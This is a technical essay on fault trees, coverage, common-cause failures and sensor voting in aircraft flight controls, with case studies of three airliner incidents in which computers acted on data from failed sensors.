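| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
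| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

If each vane's failure probability of 10⁻⁴ is per hour of flight, a design that withdraws the function will lose it 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. This is acceptable only if losing the function is a minor event. If the loss is major, the designer needs a third vane or a good diagnosis. Misclassifying an event's severity therefore sets the wrong target for the rest of the design. Boeing made this mistake when it classed an unintended activation of MCAS as major.

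Also, no single failure may cause a catastrophic event, however low the event's calculated probability. The FAA counts any set of failures as one failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. Two vanes that freeze in the same cloud therefore count as one failure.

Manufacturers commonly follow ARP4761A, a 2023 revision of an industry standard from SAE International. They first list the aircraft's functions and classify the effects of each one being lost or acting wrongly. They then draw fault trees for the proposed design and divide the target for each top event among the branches. They also search separately for single causes, such as a fire or a burst tyre, that could defeat several branches at once. When the design is finished, they recalculate the trees with data on the actual equipment.

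### Coverage

To repair the faulty tree for two vanes, an analyst needs the system's *coverage*, the probability that it recovers, given that a fault has occurred. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a model that follows each fault to one of three outcomes:

- *Transient restoration*: the fault disappears and the system recovers without discarding anything, for example by repeating an instruction. Most faults in computers are of this kind.
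- *Permanent coverage*: the system establishes that the fault is permanent, isolates the faulty unit and removes it.
- *Single-point failure*: the fault brings down the whole system, even if there are healthy spares.

The probabilities of these outcomes, r, c and s, add up to 1. A fault leads to single-point failure if its error spreads undetected, if the system detects the error but cannot isolate the faulty unit, or if the recovery procedure disables the wrong unit.

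The handbook's example is a computer with three processors and two memories connected by a bus. It needs one processor and one memory to work. The ordinary fault tree has three minimal cut sets: all three processors, both memories, or the bus. If each processor and memory fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴, the computer fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸, ignoring the bus. Nearly all of that probability comes from both memories failing.

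The coverage model adds five more cut sets, because an uncovered fault in any processor or memory can make the computer fail by itself. If only one fault in 1,000 is uncovered, these cut sets add 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the probability of failure, which is 50 times the probability calculated without them. Most of the risk then comes from faults that prevent the computer from using its spare processors and memories.

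### When two units are better than three

Coverage gives a simpler form of the earlier comparison between a pair with diagnosis and a vote among three. Leave out transient faults, so that c has the same meaning as in Sklaroff's formula, and let R again be the probability that one unit works for the whole mission. The pair then succeeds with probability

R₂ = R² + 2cR(1 − R),

and it is more reliable than the vote exactly when c is greater than R.

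If units A and B both work, the vote succeeds whatever the third unit does. If exactly one of them works, the third unit decides the vote, and it is right with probability R. A vote among three units is therefore equivalent to a pair whose diagnosis has a coverage of R. A pair does better than the vote only if its diagnosis is more reliable than the third unit it replaces.

The more reliable the units, therefore, the more accurate the diagnosis must be for a pair to outperform a vote among three. When each unit works 90 percent of the time, a pair with a diagnosis that is right 95 percent of the time fails less often than the vote, but when each unit works 99.99 percent of the time, a pair with the same diagnosis fails far more often. The Shuttle's short self-test covered 88.7 percent of the critical hardware in the processor. If that meant it identified 88.7 percent of failures, a pair of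 units, each with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, would fail with a probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, about 750 times as often as the vote.

When two identical vanes disagree and there is no other evidence, the chance c of identifying the faulty one is 0.5, which makes the pair no better than one vane. Any information that makes one vane more suspect raises c. If a vane fitted yesterday is ten times as likely to be faulty as the old one, blaming the new vane gives a c of 10/11, or about 0.91. That is still well below the reliability R of any vane suitable for an aircraft.

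The comparison assumes that the units are equally reliable and fail independently, that the voter is perfect, that the system never removes a unit when nothing is wrong, and that the voting system does no diagnosis. A designer can combine voting and diagnosis, as the SIFT computer did. If three units vote until one fails, and the system then removes it and relies on diagnosis for the remaining two, a second failure is fatal only if the diagnosis is wrong. With q = 10⁻⁴ and c = 0.999, the probability that independent failures bring down the system falls from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, provided that the first failed unit is removed before the second one fails.

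### The beta factor

These small probabilities depend on the units failing independently. The simplest correction is the *beta factor*, the fraction of a unit's failures that also affect its redundant partners. If a unit fails with probability q, the analyst adds a single basic event that disables the whole group with probability βq.

In Boyer's example, two valves each fail with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶). NASA used a generic beta factor of 0.047 for equipment that fails when called upon. With that value, the common cause adds 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, making the total 48 times as high. Adding a third valve reduces the independent part to 10⁻⁹ but leaves the common-cause part unchanged. For equipment that fails while running, the generic beta factor is 0.0235.

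For the three valves, the beta model probably overestimates the chance of losing all three, because it treats every shared failure as a loss of all three. NASA therefore starts with the beta factor and switches to a more detailed model if common-cause failures matter to the result. That model uses a separate probability that a third unit fails, given that two have. In the valve example, it lowers the estimate from 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. The correction does not lower the estimate for a vote among three sensors, because two matching failures are enough to defeat the vote.

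Service records show that redundant equipment fails together more often than it would if failures were independent. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates' *Common Cause Failures* (2008), a set of course notes, describes an airliner with three electrical power channels. Each channel failed on about 9.5 flights in 10,000, so independent failures would have disabled all three on fewer than one flight in a billion. The actual rate was several hundred times that. If the factor was 500, roughly one channel failure in 2,000 coincided with the loss of the other two, which gives a much smaller beta than NASA's generic values. The notes do not separate common causes from other effects that raised the total, such as undetected faults and the extra load that a failed channel puts on the others.

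Analysts of power plants and spacecraft used beta, and designers of fault-tolerant computers used coverage. Both add single-event cut sets to a tree that seemed to have none. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that they differ mainly in what the fault affects. A common-cause failure affects units of the same type, and the system may survive it if it has something else to fall back on. An uncovered fault in a processor can also disable memories and other devices, and usually brings down the whole computer.

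Common-cause failures and uncovered faults need different remedies. Better fault isolation does not help if ice has blocked every speed probe, because no healthy probe is left to find. Using different kinds of equipment can help, as on the BAe 146 airliner, which has two engine-driven generators, one driven by its auxiliary power unit, one driven by hydraulics, and a battery. Different equipment does not help with uncovered faults, though, if a failed generator can still feed a damaging voltage to everything connected to it.

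### A worked example

Suppose each unit fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴ in an hour of flight. One fault in 1,000 is uncovered, for example because a faulty unit jams the data bus that the others use. The beta factor is 0.01. For three units with a majority vote, the contributions are:

- two independent failures: 3q² = 3 × 10⁻⁸
- one uncovered fault: 3qs = 3 × 10⁻⁷
- one common-cause failure: βq = 10⁻⁶

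The total is 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. The independent failures that voting is meant to handle contribute only about 2 percent of it.

Adding a fourth unit makes the result worse. If the voter needs a strict majority and the system does not isolate failed units, any two failures can produce a 2–2 split. There are six possible pairs, so the probability of system failure from independent unit failures doubles to 6 × 10⁻⁸. The extra unit also adds another source of uncovered faults.

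| Design | Independent failures | Uncovered faults | Common cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three units, majority vote | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.33 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Four units, majority vote, no isolation | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.46 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two units, diagnosis right 88.7% of the time | 10⁻⁸ | 2.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 2.36 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two units, diagnosis right 99.99% of the time | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ |

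For the pairs, a fault counts as uncovered if the diagnosis is wrong or reaches no decision. In the last row, c equals R. Without the common cause, that pair fails with probability 3 × 10⁻⁸, the same as a vote among three with no uncovered faults.

None of these designs comes close to 10⁻⁹ per hour. With three voting units of this quality, the rate from independent failures alone is 30 times that limit, so the design would have to isolate failed units as well as outvote them. It would also need a beta factor below 10⁻⁵ and fewer than about three uncovered faults in a million. These figures are hard to demonstrate. Engineers would have to inject about 3,000 faults without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that at most one fault in 1,000 is uncovered, and about a million faults to show that at most three in a million are. The injected faults would also have to resemble those that occur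 in service.

Even ordinary failure rates can be very uncertain. The handbook lists data from a Space Shuttle risk model, including data for a small safety disc in the auxiliary power units. No disc had failed, and the analysts assigned a median rate of 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour with an error factor of 15, meaning they were 90 percent sure the true rate was between about 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴. A calculation with such inputs can still show reliably that one design is 50 times worse than another if both use the same parts, but it cannot distinguish 1.33 × 10⁻⁶ from 1.46 × 10⁻⁶.

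### Running the tree backwards

After a failure, an analyst can use the same cut sets for diagnosis. Each cut set that fits the evidence is a possible explanation, and its probability relative to the others indicates how plausible it is.

Suppose vane 1 disagrees with vanes 2 and 3, which agree with each other. Either vane 1 has failed on its own, with probability q, or a common cause has given the other two the same wrong reading. Take βq as the probability of that second explanation. The probability that the majority is right is then

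q / (q + βq) = 1 / (1 + β).

The failure rate cancels out, so buying better vanes does not make the majority more trustworthy unless it also lowers beta. The majority is right about 100 times in 101 at a beta of 0.01, and about 43 times in 44 at 0.0235. These figures somewhat understate how often the majority is right, because some common causes would disable all three vanes and leave no disagreement. Two vanes that fail independently could also agree by chance, but this is much less likely than a common cause.

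A majority that is right 100 times in 101 is often reliable enough to act on. But if a wrong majority causes a catastrophe, the same figures give one catastrophe per million flight hours, which is a thousand times the limit.

The average beta can also be badly wrong on a particular flight. Suppose that in severe icing two probes freeze together with probability 10⁻³, while a lone probe still fails with probability 10⁻⁴. A computer that always follows two matching sensors, whatever the weather, would then be right in only one of every 11 disagreements.

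The instrument that indicates a fault may itself be faulty. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates mention a crew who switched off every electrical generating channel because the frequency reading was outside its limits. The aircraft used one frequency meter for all the channels, and the meter was faulty. If the meter failed about as often as a channel in the three-channel system, a faulty meter would have been about 2,000 times as probable as the simultaneous loss of all three channels, even allowing for common causes. The crew switched off healthy channels because their ambiguity group did not include the meter.

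### What a static tree leaves out

An ordinary fault tree combines faults without regard to when they happen. For example, a system might have a main unit, a spare and a switch that connects the spare if the main unit fails. If the switch breaks before the main unit, the spare can't take over, but if it breaks after connecting the spare, the system keeps running. An AND gate joining the switch and the main unit counts both orders as failures. Over a short mission the two orders are about equally likely, so the gate gives roughly twice the correct probability.

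*Dynamic fault trees* add gates for such cases. A *priority AND gate* produces an output only if its inputs occur in a set order. A *spare gate* brings in replacements one at a time and can give an idle spare a lower failure rate than an active one. A *functional dependency gate* disables a group of units when something they all depend on, such as a network connection, fails.

Software usually solves these trees by turning them into a *Markov model*, which lists the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. For the pair with diagnosis, the states are both units working, one unit working, and system failure. If each unit fails at rate λ, the system leaves the first state at rate 2λ. A fraction c of those failures leaves one unit working, and the rest bring down the system. With one unit working, the system fails at rate λ. Solving the model's equations gives a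 system reliability of R² + 2cR(1 − R), as before.

The advantage of a Markov model is that an analyst can add states, such as one in which a unit has failed but the system has not yet removed it. Suppose three units vote, each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the system takes a minute to isolate a failed one. First failures occur at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the chance that either of the other two units fails during the next minute is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. The product is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which equals the whole allowance for a catastrophic event. If isolation takes an hour, the rate is 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

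The drawback of Markov models is their size, since thirty components that can each be working or failed have more than a billion combinations. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend dividing the tree into independent parts and using Markov models only for the parts where order matters. Three separate models with 1,000 states each are easy to solve, but a single combined model would have a billion states. Zeller and Montrone (2021), in *Combination of Component Fault Trees and Markov Chains*, similarly attach Markov chains to individual components of an ordinary tree. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes a program that generates only part of the state space and calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds from it. Temporary faults are still hard to model, and *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) lists a more rigorous treatment of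 them as future work.

*Latent* faults, which nobody notices when they occur, reduce coverage over time. Suppose a monitor fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. On average, it has a 0.5 percent chance of being in a failed state at any moment, so even a perfect design would have a coverage of only 0.995. The FAA accepts a limit of 1/1,000 on the failure rate multiplied by the time the fault can remain hidden, so this monitor would need a test every 100 hours.

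Until recently, US rules allowed manufacturers to certify aircraft that a hidden fault could leave one failure away from catastrophe. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* rule, which took effect on 26 September 2024, requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures if either could stay hidden for more than one flight. In 2010, an advisory group had recommended consistent rules on hidden faults, and Europe adopted its recommendations in 2020.

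Coverage models begin with a fault, so they leave out false alarms. If a monitor removes healthy units ten times as often as units fail, each unit drops out 11 times as often as it would from failures alone, and the chance of losing two out of three rises about 120-fold.

The model also treats removing the wrong unit, failing to decide, and spreading a wrong output as the same outcome. These may be equally bad for a spacecraft's only computer. If the system has a safe state, failing to decide can be harmless, and the analyst should put that outcome in a separate tree.

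Design errors are the hardest to include. If three computers run identical software, an error in it affects all three on the same input, so beta is close to 1. Separate versions help only to the extent that their errors differ. The FAA asks manufacturers for *development assurance* rather than a probability for such errors. Development assurance is a disciplined process of stating requirements, checking them and testing the result, and it becomes stricter as the possible harm increases.

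The agency also considers it currently infeasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. If specialists judge that the crew will recognise a warning and can respond without excessive workload, the analysis may assume that the crew will succeed. For a fault that the pilots have to isolate, this assumption means a coverage of 1. NASA's analysts assign probabilities to human error, although Stamatelatos and colleagues say that these estimates often have to rely on expert opinion. Even an uncertain estimate shows how much the result depends on the crew, whereas assuming success hides this.

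### Accidents in which no component fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes a more basic criticism in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), arguing that many accidents in complex systems happen without any component failing. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. The sensors in its legs probably produced a brief signal when the legs unfolded during the descent, as engineers knew they could. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and the software both did what their specifications required.

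Her alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts draw the controllers in a system, including people, with the commands they give and the information they receive. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, not to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or too late. They then look for reasons a controller might do any of these, especially a wrong belief about the state of the system.

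In the case of the two vanes, the analysts would ask when pushing the nose down is dangerous. It is dangerous, for example, when the real angle of attack is low but the computer's reading is high. A failed vane could cause that error, but so could a wrong calibration or a computer that keeps an old value. The analysts would ask the same questions about the pilots, who may not know that the computer is pushing the nose down or why. An analyst who starts from a list of component failures could miss those possibilities.

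Defenders of fault trees can reply that an analyst can include such causes. A tree for the Mars lander could have contained the basic event "software mistakes leg movement for landing", which would have been a cut set with one member. Stamatelatos and colleagues allow software and human errors as basic events. But they concede much of Leveson's point when they say that a tree covers only the faults the analyst considers realistic. STPA also depends on its analysts' imagination, though its questions prompt them to consider more possible causes.

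STPA does not produce probabilities, so it can show that a computer might remove the wrong vane, but not whether the diagnosis is good enough to take the place of a third vane. Leveson does not consider this a great loss, because she thinks probabilities for software and design errors have little meaning. For hardware with a long service record, however, comparing c with R is useful, as is a calculation showing that common causes contribute 75 percent of the risk. But the FAA's guidance says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable.

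The history of the Space Shuttle supports Leveson's doubts about completeness. Boyer accepts that methods such as fault trees are typically poor at finding risks from complex interactions that have little to do with how the designers meant the parts to work together. He shows a calculation in which analysts took a late risk model of the Shuttle and undid the design changes one at a time. The estimated risk was about 1 in 10 for early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. It dropped only after engineers fixed something that had failed, rather than falling smoothly as they gained experience.

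## Three flights on which the computers acted on data from failed sensors

A fault tree includes only the combinations of faults that its analysts thought of, and others sometimes occur in service. On three airliners between 2005 and 2008, false sensor data reached the flight controls even though each aircraft also had working sensors. An Airbus A320 crashed, an Airbus A330 threw passengers against its ceiling, and a Boeing 777 pitched up until its stall warning sounded.

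### Two frozen vanes that agreed

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an A320, took off from Perpignan in southern France. The crew were checking the aircraft's systems before the airline returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft. David and Sartorius (2011), in *Hands across the sea*, report that the workers did not protect the angle-of-attack sensors, although the procedure required it. Water entered the housings of at least two of the three sensors and froze at 32,000 feet.

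According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigators' final report, vane 1 stuck at 4.2 degrees and vane 2 at 3.7. These were normal angles for cruise, so comparing the three vanes would have revealed little until the aircraft slowed down.

The crew then tested the stall protection. As the aircraft descended through about 4,000 feet, the captain let the speed fall from 167 knots and pulled his sidestick fully back, expecting the computers to limit the angle of attack. They did not, because the frozen vanes still indicated about 4 degrees. At 99 knots, with the nose 18.6 degrees up, vane 3 set off the stall warning.

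It is less clear what the flight control computers had done with vane 3. Satcom Guru (2019), an aviation blog, says that the two frozen vanes outvoted it. That could mean the computers had rejected vane 3, or that they still accepted it but its reading made no difference. Neither David and Sartorius nor the Flight Safety Foundation says which. The stall warning proves only that vane 3 was working and that the warning system was using it. The aircraft was still in normal law, which fits both possibilities because an A320 stays in normal law after losing one air data computer.

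The protection would have failed even if the computers had not rejected vane 3. If vane 3 read 15 degrees, the middle of the three readings would still be 4.2 degrees, and the average of vanes 1 and 2 would be 3.95 degrees. Either value would leave the protection inactive.

A check against airspeed would have favoured vane 3. An aircraft that slows from 167 to 99 knots without moving its flaps needs nearly three times the angle of attack, measured from the angle that gives no lift, to produce the same lift. The two vanes that stayed near 4 degrees throughout were almost certainly wrong, even though they agreed with each other.

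The crew did not know that the vanes had frozen. Their displays marked the speeds at which the protection should act, but David and Sartorius report that the frozen vanes had made these speeds wrong too. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the protection acts at four times the frozen angle. Lift is proportional to the angle times the square of the speed, so a computer that relies on the frozen angle always puts the limit at half the current speed, and the aircraft never reaches it. For example, the limit is about 84 knots when the aircraft is flying at 167 knots, and about 50 knots when it has slowed to 99.

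The pilots could have used minimum speeds calculated in advance from the aircraft's weight. Airbus's manual for such flights requires a briefing on those speeds, a height of at least 10,000 feet, and a plan for stopping the test if the system does not work. The crew did not review the speed or height limits. They were in effect running an active test for a fault, and they should have stopped when the protection did not act.

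When the warning sounded, the captain added power and pushed the nose down. The aircraft rolled and pitched violently, which made the measured airspeeds diverge. The flight control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers and changed to direct law, which has no automatic trim. The automatic trim had already moved the stabiliser fully nose-up, and the captain did not move it back by hand, so he could not hold the nose down even with the stick fully forward. The recordings stop 62 seconds after the first warning. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* records that all seven people on board died.

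Comparison had therefore misled the computers in two ways. The frozen vanes passed because they agreed, while the air data computers failed because the aircraft's motion made them disagree.

Frozen vanes can also activate the protection when the aircraft is flying safely. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* describes a later flight on which two vanes froze and the computers rejected the healthy third air data unit. The crew switched off a second unit, which put the aircraft into alternate law and removed the protection. They could then re-engage the autopilot. Airbus warned operators that if two or three vanes freeze at the same angle, an increase in Mach number may activate the protection. The Pamplona flight shows that these computers can reject a healthy unit when two faulty ones agree, but not that they did so near Perpignan.

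A US Department of Transportation rule requires airlines to replace the flight control computers on this family of aircraft with versions that better detect blocked vanes, including several blocked at once. Voting alone cannot detect the blockage if most of the vanes have frozen. A monitor could instead look for a vane that stays still while the aircraft's speed changes.

### Spikes 1.2 seconds apart

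Seven weeks before the Perpignan crash, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. It had three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs), which compute speed, angle of attack, attitude and acceleration from sensor data. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes, while the other two worked normally. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pushed the nose down in response to spikes in the angle of attack values.

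Mid-value selection would have ignored a spike from one unit, since the middle of 50, 2 and 2 is 2. Airbus had used a different method for angle of attack because of where the vanes are. According to an ATSB interim report quoted on a pilots' forum in *AF 447 Thread No. 5*, vane 1 is on the left and vanes 2 and 3 are on the right. If the air meets the nose at a sideways angle, the vanes on the two sides can give different readings.

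Suppose the left vane reads 3 degrees and both right vanes read 5. The middle value is 5, the same as the right side's reading, while the average of vanes 1 and 2 is 4, which gives the two sides equal weight. But an average includes half of any error in either vane, so the designers had to add another defence against bad readings.

The method worked as follows:

1. About 20 times a second, the computers compared the three angles with one another.
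2. If all three were valid and consistent, the computers used the average of vanes 1 and 2.
3. If vane 1 or vane 2 moved too far from the other two, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
4. They then returned to the current average.
5. If a unit stayed too far from the middle value for more than a second without a break, the computers rejected its air data.

These steps dealt with a single short spike, which would be over before the 1.2 seconds ended. They also dealt with a lasting error, because the computers would reject the unit before they stopped using the held value. The gap was a second short spike that arrived just as the hold ended. In this example, the true angle is 2 degrees and each spike reads 50:

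| Time | Vane 1 | Vanes 2 and 3 | Angle the computers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2° | 2° | 2°, the current average |
| 0.05 s | 50° | 2° | 2°, held from before the spike |
| 0.10 to 1.20 s | 2° | 2° | 2°, still held |
| 1.25 s | 50° | 2° | 26°, the current average |

At 26 degrees an airliner would be well into a stall, so pushing the nose down would be the right response if the reading were correct. The computers still had matching readings from two healthy vanes, which was enough information to ignore the spike, but their method did not use it at that moment.

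The command lasted less than two seconds and threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. The nose dropped again less than three minutes later, though not as far, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

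The faulty unit detected only part of its own failure. It marked its inertial data, such as pitch attitude, as invalid and generated a fault message. But it kept sending its air data, including angle of attack, as valid, without alerting the crew that those values were wrong. The crew also received many other warnings, most of them false. They could tell that unit 1 had a fault, but they had no reason to expect the flight controls to act on its angle-of-attack data.

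The ATSB found that the unit's processor had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. For example, an altitude labelled as an angle of attack would look like a wild jump in the angle. The investigators could not establish what caused this. They judged a software bug, a hardware fault and radio interference unlikely, and had too little evidence to tell whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip.

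The nose-down command was the only one of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The ATSB considered a worse outcome very unlikely and classed the event as hazardous, for which the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the design met its target. However, a single event is weak evidence for such a low rate. The record shows only that the true rate is below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with 95 percent confidence.

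Units of this model produced such spikes three times in over 128 million hours of operation, including on the accident flight. The other two occurrences did not upset the aircraft. One was on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, and the other involved the same unit on the same aircraft in September 2006, two years before the accident. A unit with this fault worked normally after a restart. The fleet average of one failure in 43 million hours is therefore a poor guide to how often a unit that has already failed once will fail again.

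According to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, Airbus's interim revision of the method still averaged vanes 1 and 2 but no longer used the 1.2-second hold to wait out a bad value. Instead, it checked each angle for oscillation to find the unit producing bad values, and rejected that unit's air data.

### A failed accelerometer brought back into use

The computers can also correctly identify a failed component and later use its data again. On 1 August 2005 Malaysia Airlines flight 124, a Boeing 777, was climbing out of Perth for Kuala Lumpur when its displays showed it was near both its maximum speed and its stall speed. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and the indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the event to an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier.

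The 777 has one ADIRU with spare parts inside it, including six accelerometers to measure acceleration in three directions. If any three are enough to work out the acceleration, the unit could lose one and still have the two surplus readings it needs to identify the next to fail.

Accelerometer 5 failed in June 2001. Most failed accelerometers read zero, but this one produced high values. The ADIRU excluded it and recorded a maintenance message, so the diagnosis had worked up to this point.

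The unit restarted whenever someone shut down the aircraft's electrical system. The aircraft's maintenance computer still had a record of the failure in its memory, but the ADIRU's software did not check that memory when it started. When accelerometer 6 failed in 2005, the software correctly excluded it but, in the same calculation, began using accelerometer 5 again. About a second later the aircraft began to pitch up. The false values reached the outputs for the flight controls but not those for navigation.

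Every version of the software contained the error, but other functions suppressed its effect in an early version. A revision in December 1998 removed that protection. Later versions could also bring a part back into use if a fault seemed to have passed. This is sensible for temporary faults, but a restart is poor evidence that a part has recovered if it also erases the record of why the part was excluded.

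The crew had correct pitch and roll on their main displays and correct standby instruments, but they could not tell which indications to trust. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The automatic throttle then added power in response to the false low speed. He pulled the levers back and tried to disconnect the automatic throttle. Because he left its arming switches on, it started again during the approach. When he tried each autopilot in turn, the aircraft banked and its nose dropped. He flew back to Perth by hand and landed safely.

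Boeing had provided a checklist for unreliable airspeed for its other aircraft types but not for the 777. The ADIRU was supposed to reject bad data by itself, so the designers did not expect 777 pilots to need one.

Johnson and Holloway argue in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* that this is a general hazard of masking. When masking hides the loss of a spare, mechanics may leave the failed part in place, and pilots do not learn how little protection remains. When a further fault gets through, probably nobody has trained for it, because the designers believed the system would handle it.

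One of the ADIRU's four processors failed in November 2004 and one of its six gyroscopes in May 2005, but neither failure produced a new kind of message. Boeing required airlines to replace the unit only after a warning appeared on the cockpit display, and then within three days. That warning did not appear until the second accelerometer failed. Until then, Boeing told investigators, airlines decided whether to replace the unit on "an economic basis, not a safety basis".

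Accelerometer 5 stayed in the aircraft for 1,510 days after it failed. If a second accelerometer is equally likely to fail on any day, a second failure before the repair is about 500 times as likely with a wait of 1,510 days as with a wait of three.

Johnson and Holloway accept that masking keeps essential functions working, reduces the crew's workload and lets mechanics concentrate on urgent repairs. Telling the pilots in 2001 that accelerometer 5 had failed would not have revealed the software error. The stronger lesson is about maintenance, because replacing the unit after that first failure would have prevented this upset even if nobody knew about the error.

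The ATSB concluded that another layer of masking prevented a more severe upset. The primary flight computers used mid-value selection to compare the ADIRU's accelerations with those from a separate backup unit. Boeing had added this function to moderate abnormal outputs from the ADIRU, and kept it even after analysis and testing indicated that such outputs could not occur. At the time, airlines were allowed to fly a 777 with the backup unit not working. Boeing advised against this eight days after the incident.

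The FAA ordered airlines to return to the earlier software that suppressed the error, and the manufacturer later produced a version that removed the error. Tests of the new version included making several internal parts fail and then restarting the unit, a sequence the original certification tests had not covered. In December 2006 Boeing gave 777 crews a checklist for unreliable airspeed.

### What went wrong in each design

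| | XL Airways 888T | Qantas 72 | Malaysia Airlines 124 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Two of three vanes froze near 4 degrees | One of three ADIRUs sent brief spikes | One accelerometer in 2001, another in 2005 |
| What the system detected | Neither frozen vane, as far as the crew could tell | Invalid inertial data and differences in angle of attack | Both failures |
| What it isolated | Neither frozen vane | The inertial part of unit 1, but not its air data | Both accelerometers, but it did not retain the first diagnosis |
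| What the computers did | Left the stall protection inactive, then dropped automatic trim | Pushed the nose down twice | Used the old accelerometer's data and pitched the nose up |
| What the crew could know | Minimum speeds calculated in advance, had they reviewed them | Unit 1 had a fault, but they had no message about its air data | Speed warnings conflicted, while attitude displays were correct |

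On the Perpignan flight, the majority of the sensors was misleading. A majority is likely to be right when sensors rarely fail from a common cause, but these three had just been through the same careless rinse. A fourth identical vane might have frozen too, so checking the vanes against airspeed would have been more useful than adding more of them.

On Qantas 72, most of the angle readings were right, but the method for masking the fault did not always follow the majority. Ordinary mid-value selection would have stopped the spikes, but it would have given a less accurate angle when the aircraft was flying slightly sideways. Designers have to weigh that small, frequent error against a large, very rare one, and Airbus's analysis had not fully considered the rare one.

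The 777 had the most complete diagnosis of the three aircraft, but it failed because it did not retain that diagnosis. The accelerometer had to stay excluded through every restart until a mechanic replaced it. A coverage calculation that counted the fault as handled in June 2001 would not have included this failure.

After all three flights, the changes to the computers improved diagnosis and did not add sensors. The revised computers check for blocked vanes, reject a unit whose angle oscillates, and keep a failed accelerometer out of use. This supports the case for diagnosis, but diagnostic software also readmitted the accelerometer on the 777 and rejected three air data computers on the A320. On the 777, a simple vote, kept as a precaution, limited the harm.

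### The faults that leave no accident report

These flights cannot show how often voting fails, because investigators studied them for the harm or danger that followed. If two good vanes override a bad one and the flight continues normally, there is usually nothing to investigate. The 737 MAX and Air France 447 accidents were also studied because of their outcomes, so comparing accidents cannot establish whether masking, diagnosis or withdrawal is safest.

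Very many cases could be missing. At the illustrative rate used for the fault trees, 10⁻⁴ failures per hour for each vane, aircraft with three vanes would have about 8,400 vane failures in 28 million flight hours. The real number may be quite different, but even if it were much smaller, a single nose-down command would be a rare exception. The ATSB described the A330's method as generally very effective.

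An uneventful flight does not prove that the design worked. After the 777 incident, the ADIRU's manufacturer searched its records and found four other units in which two accelerometers had failed. None had produced a reported false output, apparently because those accelerometers had not failed with high values. The software may have had the same error on those flights without visible effect.

Maintenance records can fill part of this gap. The 777's ADIRU had stored the dates of its masked failures in 2001, 2004 and 2005, and similar records from a whole fleet would show how many faults redundancy had masked. The records would omit any fault that the unit failed to detect, such as the false air data on Qantas 72.

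## Whether redundant versions fail independently

Voting hides some program failures in service, but experimenters can count them in a laboratory by running several programs on the same inputs and comparing each output with the known correct one. This also shows them every case in which the wrong programs outnumber the right ones.

These counts matter because a majority vote reliably identifies the faulty unit only if wrong units seldom agree with each other. On the Perpignan flight, the two frozen vanes agreed. Voting needs little help from diagnosis if such agreement is rare, but when it is common, adding more units of the same kind helps little.

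Engineers have some reason to expect hardware to fail independently, because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, an account of a NASA study, warns against assuming the same of software, whose failures come from design faults that identical copies share. In the late 1970s Chen and Avižienis therefore proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification and a voter selects the majority output. The large gains expected from this method depend on separate teams making different mistakes.

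### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a direct test of the assumption that redundant versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The program checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produces 241 true-or-false results.

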